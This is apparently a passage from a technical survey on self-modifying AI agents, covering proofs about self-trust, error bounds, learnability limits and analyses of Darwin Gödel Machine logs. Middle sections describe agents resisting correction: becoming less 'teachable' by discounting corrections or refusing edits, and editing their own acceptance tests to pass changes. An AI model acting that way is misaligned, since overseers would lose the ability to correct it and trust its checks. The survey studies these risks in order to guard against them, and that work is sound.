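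In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that if the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because another policy always behaves identically without self-modification and is worth just as much. But this agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it has no later decision-maker to trust, and no powerful agent could work this way in practice.

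A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, without remembering its first choice. Two green choices earn $10, two red ones earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore chooses red, although it would gain by rewriting itself to always choose green, which is the best policy.

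The theorem for this kind of agent excludes such cases by assumption. It also assumes that a modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches and have not yet found a version of logical induction that would replace these assumptions. The theorems are also about agents that have no reason to change their rules, so they are little help to an agent whose rules need improvement.

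### How much proof an emendation needs

The agents in these results have to meet different standards before they change anything:

| Agent | What it needs before a change |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's M₁ | A proof that the change will achieve its goal |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | A proof that the change has a higher expected utility than continuing to search |
| Doyle's agent | A change with the highest expected utility, whether or not it can prove this |

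The driver's rule of assuming that his car works fails by M₁'s standard, because the car will not start on ten mornings in a thousand. A Gödel machine could adopt the rule if its axioms included the car's failure rate and how bad each mistake would be. Doyle's driver can adopt it using a rough estimate of how often the car starts, so the Löbian obstacle does not prevent him from rationally revising his rules.

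An agent could also approve a successor, M₂, without a proof that it is trustworthy. The agent can consistently assign a probability below 1 to its proof system being sound. Suppose this probability is 0.99, and building M₂ is worth 100 if the system is sound and −500 if it is not. The expected value of building M₂ is then 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 94. If the agent could achieve only 60 by itself, it should build M₂, even though Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that M₂ will never make a mistake.

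The agent still needs a basis for the 0.99 figure. If it relies only on its own proofs to estimate how reliable its proofs are, it is like Lewis's fortune-teller, who consulted her crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable. It would do better to compare its conclusions with results it can check independently.

Proof still has an advantage when an agent makes many changes. Suppose each of 100 unproved changes has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm. The chance that all of them are harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the agent has instead proved all 100 harmless in a system it thinks is 99 per cent likely to be sound and have true axioms, the chance is at least 99 per cent, because the proofs all depend on the same system and the doubt about it counts only once.

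Agents can get this protection only for claims that follow from what they already know. The agent that relies on gauge K could prove that a shorter version of its law permits the same states as the current one. With four attitudes, it would have to check only sixteen subsets. But it cannot prove that the gauge is still accurate enough to justify the law, and must judge this from how often K's readings have been wrong.

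## Changing rules on limited evidence

An agent that cannot prove a change is worthwhile can try it and measure the results, but these can easily mislead it if it tries many changes on few cases. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks and tests 100 edits to its rules on 100 tasks each, and none of the edits makes any difference. The scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 100 scores will average about 62.5 per cent. If the agent adopts that edit, it will seem to have gained 12.5 points, but its true success rate will still be 50 per cent.

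The chance that at least one of these 100 edits scores 60 or more is about 94 per cent, even though the chance for any one of them is less than 3 per cent. An agent that looks only at the winner's score could therefore mistake luck for improvement. It could discover the mistake by testing the winner on new tasks, where it would average 50. If the agent instead keeps the first score as the one to beat, it may also reject later edits that are real improvements. For example, if the winner scored 62, an edit that raised the true success rate to 55 per cent would beat that score only about one time in fifteen.

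### How small errors of choice can grow

Larger tests make such mistakes smaller, but an agent that relies on estimates will still sometimes choose a change that is slightly worse than the best. Everitt and colleagues' theorem says that a realistic agent adopts only policies as good as its first, but it does not cover this agent because it assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the theorem's model, in which each action also selects the next policy, but allows four kinds of imperfection. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor of γ per step, so an agent's total future utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

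| Imperfection | Size of the error | Greatest loss from step *t* onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | The agent's choice is worth up to ε less than the best one | ε/γ^(*t*−1), but at most 1/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong utility function | Its utility for each step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong beliefs | Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
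| Impatience | It discounts the future too heavily | An amount that depends only on the two discount factors |

Only the first loss grows with time. If γ is 0.9, the agent's discounted future utility is at most 10. If ε is 0.1, an agent that chooses imperfectly can lose 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23, and all 10 by step 45.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to ε may overlook a large loss if it is far enough in the future. With the figures above, the agent could adopt a chain of policies that act perfectly for 44 steps and achieve nothing afterwards. At step 1, this appears to lose only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. A perfectly rational agent has an ε of 0, so it cannot overlook any loss. Tětek and colleagues recover the earlier theorem in this case. But for any ε above 0, the agent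 may eventually lose everything.

The bound limits the average loss over what the agent might observe, so the loss can also come from one unlikely event. The same agent could adopt a policy that becomes useless after a first observation with a 1% chance of occurring. The agent would lose 9 in that case, but its expected loss is only 0.09. A test on 100 independent runs would miss this flaw more than a third of the time.

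The other three imperfections are less dangerous in this respect. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by that function, and has no reason to install a successor that would do worse by it. If its utility function is off by 0.01 and γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 from any step onwards, and the same limit would apply if it could not modify itself.

These are worst cases, and an imperfect agent need not deteriorate at all. By its own discounted standard, it never loses more than ε. The result matters to anyone who cares about the later steps for their own sake. Tětek and colleagues think designers are likely to care about them this way, because they may use discounting only to make planning manageable. The model leaves out people who could correct the agent along the way.

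More encouragingly, the theorem also shows that if the agent's choice at some point is still within ε of the best, it can lose at most ε from then on by having changed its policy. It can lose more only if its successor chooses worse than the original agent did. So the agent should be most careful when changing the rules by which it chooses.

### Whether the agent can still learn

Tětek and colleagues take the size of the agent's errors as given. In practice, that size depends on how much the agent can learn from its evidence, which a change of rules can also affect. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that revises its own way of learning can still learn from a limited sample.

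Suppose an agent predicts floods from the readings of gauge K, using a rule of the form "predict a flood if the reading is above *x*". The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. This class has VC dimension 1, because its rules can give either answer for a single reading, but no rule can predict a flood at the lower of two readings and none at the higher.

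If the agent instead predicts a flood whenever some polynomial of degree *d* in the reading is positive, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. With degree 19, the agent can perfectly fit any record of 20 different readings, even if coin tosses determined which ones were labeled as floods. A perfect fit to those readings is therefore no evidence that the predictor will be right about the next one.

Wang and colleagues prove when an agent can be guaranteed to come close, with high probability, to the best available predictor after a number of cases fixed in advance. The guarantee must hold whatever process generates the cases, as long as the cases are independent and the process does not change. Such a guarantee exists if and only if the combined set of predictors, from every class the agent could reach by its own rule for accepting changes, has a finite VC dimension.

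The limit on VC dimension must apply to all the classes an agent could use, taken together, and not only to each one. Suppose an agent raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves the fit. Each class it uses has a finite VC dimension, but if nothing caps the degree, the union of all the classes it could use has an infinite one. Each change looks justified when the agent makes it, because the larger class fits the present evidence better.

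Wang and colleagues derive both halves of the theorem by applying classical results to a new object, the set of predictors an agent can reach by changing itself. An agent outside the boundary can still learn from an unlimited series of classes if it demands more evidence for more complex predictors, but the number of cases it needs depends on the true pattern and so can't be stated in advance. Wang and colleagues also accept that large neural networks often perform much better than worst-case bounds suggest.

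An agent can also lose the ability to learn by simplifying itself. If it switches to a machine with a fixed number of memory states, it may be unable to learn even a rule of the form "above *x*". There are more possible values of *x* than memory states, so two samples that require different thresholds can leave the agent in the same state. Saving memory can thus do lasting harm, even though it doesn't enlarge the agent's set of possible predictors.

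### A test with two conditions

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it meets two conditions:

- **Capacity:** the new class of predictors lies within a family that the designer fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K(*m*), a limit set according to the number *m* of training cases.
- **Validation:** on a separate set of cases, the new predictor's error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.

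Here ε is a margin for chance, large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within ε of its true error. The old predictor's true error may be as much as ε below its measured error, and the new one's as much as ε above, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ guarantees a true improvement of at least τ. Because ε covers the whole family at once, the guarantee holds however many changes the agent tries. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so if that error starts at 0.5, the lowest attainable error is 0.2, and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

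In the example of the 100 worthless edits, a standard bound for a fixed list of candidates puts ε at about 20 points if the agent uses 100 tasks and wants 95 per cent confidence. Even with τ set to 0, an edit must beat the present rules by about 41 points. The worthless edit that scored 62.5 would almost certainly fail, but so would most edits that really raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent. With 10,000 tasks, the required margin falls to about 4 points. As with Heiner's condition for departing from a rule, an agent may do best to refuse changes it cannot judge reliably, even though some of them would have been good.

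The guarantee holds only if the process behind the data stays the same, so it would not cover an ageing gauge. It also fails if the agent can edit the test, because an agent that wants more of its changes accepted has reason to reduce the margin or enlarge the permitted family. Wang and colleagues suggest making the test unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the test to preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the regress. An unchangeable test, like any permanent rule, prevents the agent from correcting its designer's mistakes. If the designer chose a family too simple to describe the river, the agent could never adopt a better one.

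### Remaining open to correction

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply this condition on learning to safety. They argue that a self-modifying agent is safe only if it behaves acceptably now and remains "teachable", meaning that it can still absorb corrections after any change its designers let it make. Tests of its present behaviour cannot show that it will remain teachable. For example, the gauge agent would still pass the same tests just after repealing its law about inspecting K.

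The position paper goes beyond the theorem and describes how an agent could stop learning specifically from people. The agent might discard concepts that a correction depends on, give corrections less weight than other evidence, or refuse later edits that would make it easier to correct. It might also treat a correction as a special case. If told that K was wrong on Thursday, it could add an exception for Thursday and keep trusting K under the same conditions on other days.

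The paper also argues that agents will often have an incentive to become less teachable, because corrections can interfere with pursuing their goals. This extends Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and needs similar premises. An agent whose fixed goal is to satisfy people's values would have reason to stay teachable, since corrections are evidence of what those values are. The incentive is therefore plausible for agents with other goals, but it does not follow from self-modification alone.

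To guard against it, Wang and colleagues propose giving an agent a fixed set of corrections after it changes itself, then measuring how far its behaviour shifts, including in cases the corrections do not mention. The agent would have to reject any edit that lowered this responsiveness below a set minimum. Designers could also reserve some of the agent's capacity to adapt, so that ordinary optimisation cannot use it up. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance.

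A small experiment on a synthetic classification task illustrates the idea. One learner stopped when the sum of its update steps reached 2.40, and another continued to 5.76.

| Measure | Stopped early | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar cases | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain in accuracy from the same corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

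Accuracy hardly changed, while the gap between test and training loss nearly doubled and the gain from corrections fell by 11.8 per cent. But the last two differences are smaller than the reported spreads, so they are weak evidence. The experimenters also chose when each learner stopped, so neither learner modified its own rules. They call the study a toy.

### Trial in place of proof

Developers have also built systems that edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and tests each new version on programming tasks. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes how it works and analyses its public logs. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats these steps:

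1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20 per cent, if neither has had children.
2. It usually picks, at random, one of the tasks the parent failed.
3. A language model, o1, reads the log of the failed attempt, including the results of tests hidden from the parent. It then proposes an improvement, which its instructions say must not be specific to that task.
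4. A coding agent, normally the parent itself, carries out the proposal by editing the agent code.
5. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and does more if it passes a threshold. It may then join the archive and become a parent in turn.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. When the initial agent did all the editing, the best score was 39 per cent. A version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent, started at 20 per cent and never exceeded 23.3 per cent.

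The individual edits were much less impressive. Only 49 per cent of the attempts in the main run produced a working agent. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6, and the average gain was 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage over the fixed editor to improvements that build on one another, but He found no sign that better agents made better edits. Self-editing agents did produce working successors more reliably. Their success rate rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42 to 23 per cent.

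He then simulated the runs on the assumption that edits have an average effect of zero, using the spread of effects and the failure rates found in the logs. The simulated main run reached a median best score of 51 per cent, against an actual 50. The simulation gave 44 per cent for the fixed editor, against an actual 39, and 24 per cent without the archive, against an actual 23. So selection could account for the rise even if the edits were no better than blind variation. Because the simulation takes its settings from the same runs, it does not show that this is what happened.

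Unlike the 100 worthless edits, some edits in the simulated main run really are better than others, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so selection can find real improvements. An archive of tested agents can therefore get better even if nobody knows which edits will help.

### Whether edits address the failures that prompt them

The system draws a failed task at random to prompt each edit, so its logs can also be used to test whether the failure shapes the edit. If a new agent repairs 5 of its parent's 50 failures, a failure picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being among them. If edits respond to the failures that prompt them, those failures should be repaired more often than chance would predict. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

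Of the 145 edits He could assess, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while chance would have produced about 16.4 such repairs. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for the parents' other failures. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the data do not exclude a small advantage. He estimates that the test had an 89 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point advantage.

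The feedback may still have been useful despite this result, since an edit that helps with every failure equally would also show no advantage. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That may have been a good idea, but any of the three failures could have prompted it. The coding agent that made the edits saw only the proposal, not the failure.

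He therefore ran experiments in which the editor did see it. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions. He then showed it one of its failures, with the correct answer, and had it revise the instructions. The revisions corrected its answer to that question 52 per cent of the time and its other failures 27 per cent of the time, so they did reflect the evidence. But they lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 raised it. Most of the loss came from revisions that rewrote a line about the length and format of answers. Scoring the answers more leniently recovered about half of it.

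Revisions did better, raising the score by 5.4 points on average, when the instructions contained deliberately planted faulty rules, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. This is because correcting one such rule can repair many failures.

Another planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases the model saw a failure caused by this rule, and none of its revisions stopped the rule from doing harm. In six of these cases the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, although it had followed it. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The editing prompt had instructed the model to keep the format rules, but when He removed that restriction in a further test, still only 1 of 11 revisions overcame the rule. Evidently, an agent can respond to the harm done by a bad rule by obeying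 it more strictly. The classification of the diagnoses is less reliable than the scores, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether He or an AI assistant made it.

A second study, with hypotheses specified in advance, kept the question the same and varied which failed attempt the editor saw. It measured how often the revision fixed the answer to that question and how the score changed on questions not used in the editing. The table shows results for edits confined to one part of the instructions or code. The third agent answers questions about a shop's database by writing programs that use an editable library of code.

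| Agent | Editor sees the failure itself | Editor sees a similar failure | Editor sees an unrelated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69% repaired, +1.8 points | 41%, +1.6 | 31%, +1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 35%, −0.4 | 32%, +0.6 | 29%, +2.1 |
| Tool-using agent | 56%, +11.2 | 54%, +11.1 | 17%, +6.6 |

Qwen3-4B was more than twice as likely to repair a failure when shown that failure as when shown an unrelated one, but this brought no extra gain on new questions. Relevant feedback did improve the tool-using agent's score on new questions, and a similar failure was as useful as the original because the two often had the same cause. For these edits, He also used knowledge of the fault to choose which part of the code the editor could change, which is help an agent would normally lack.

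Repeated editing followed the same pattern. The study ran two editing procedures and GEPA, an existing method for optimising prompts, for eight rounds. When the instructions contained the planted rounding rule, all three removed it and gained 13 to 15 points. Without a planted fault, none changed the score by more than 0.6 points on average. This suggests that self-editing helps most when many failures share one cause that an edit can remove, although the study did not vary that factor separately.

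The evidence is limited. The controlled experiments used small models and scored each revision once, and changing only the spacing of the instructions could shift Phi-4-mini's score by up to 4 points. The logs come from a single system built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, and much stronger models might diagnose their failures better. However, two other findings that He cites are broadly consistent with this evidence. Melcer and colleagues reported in 2025 that methods for optimising prompts work about as well with deliberately wrong feedback, and Kirgis and colleagues reported in 2026 that research agents struggle to revise an approach when given feedback.

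### Self-editing and rational emendation

Doyle judges an emendation by the agent's own preferences, so an edit does not have to address the failure that prompted it. The Darwin Gödel Machine works much like the crude agent that tries modules at random and keeps the useful ones. Its changes may therefore still be rational even though they are not linked to its failures.

A better reason is that benchmark scores and the archive's rules determine whether an agent's edits to its code are kept, and the developers chose both the benchmark and the rules. The logs record what each agent changed, but they do not show that it compared the new version with the old one or preferred it.

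One could instead treat the whole system, including the archive and the tests, as the agent. It then has something like a preference for high scores and selects versions accordingly. But its variable constitution consists only of the agents' code. Everything it uses to judge that code, including the tests and its way of choosing parents, is fixed.

A language model does not automatically follow the written instructions in the controlled experiments, which is another way they differ from laws of thought. For the second study, He tried ten faulty rules and found only one that lowered either model's accuracy enough to be useful. The models did not follow rules that contradicted what they had learned, such as one that treated a week as six days. Deleting a sentence that the model already ignores would not change its constitution. Edits to program code come closer to Doyle's idea, because the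 machine executes whatever the code contains.

To test whether an agent revises its rules rationally, an experimenter would have to let it decide which changes to keep. The experimenter could give the agent a stable goal, show it a rule's record of results, and then vary that record without changing the rule. An agent that kept the rule regardless of the record would not be choosing it for its results.
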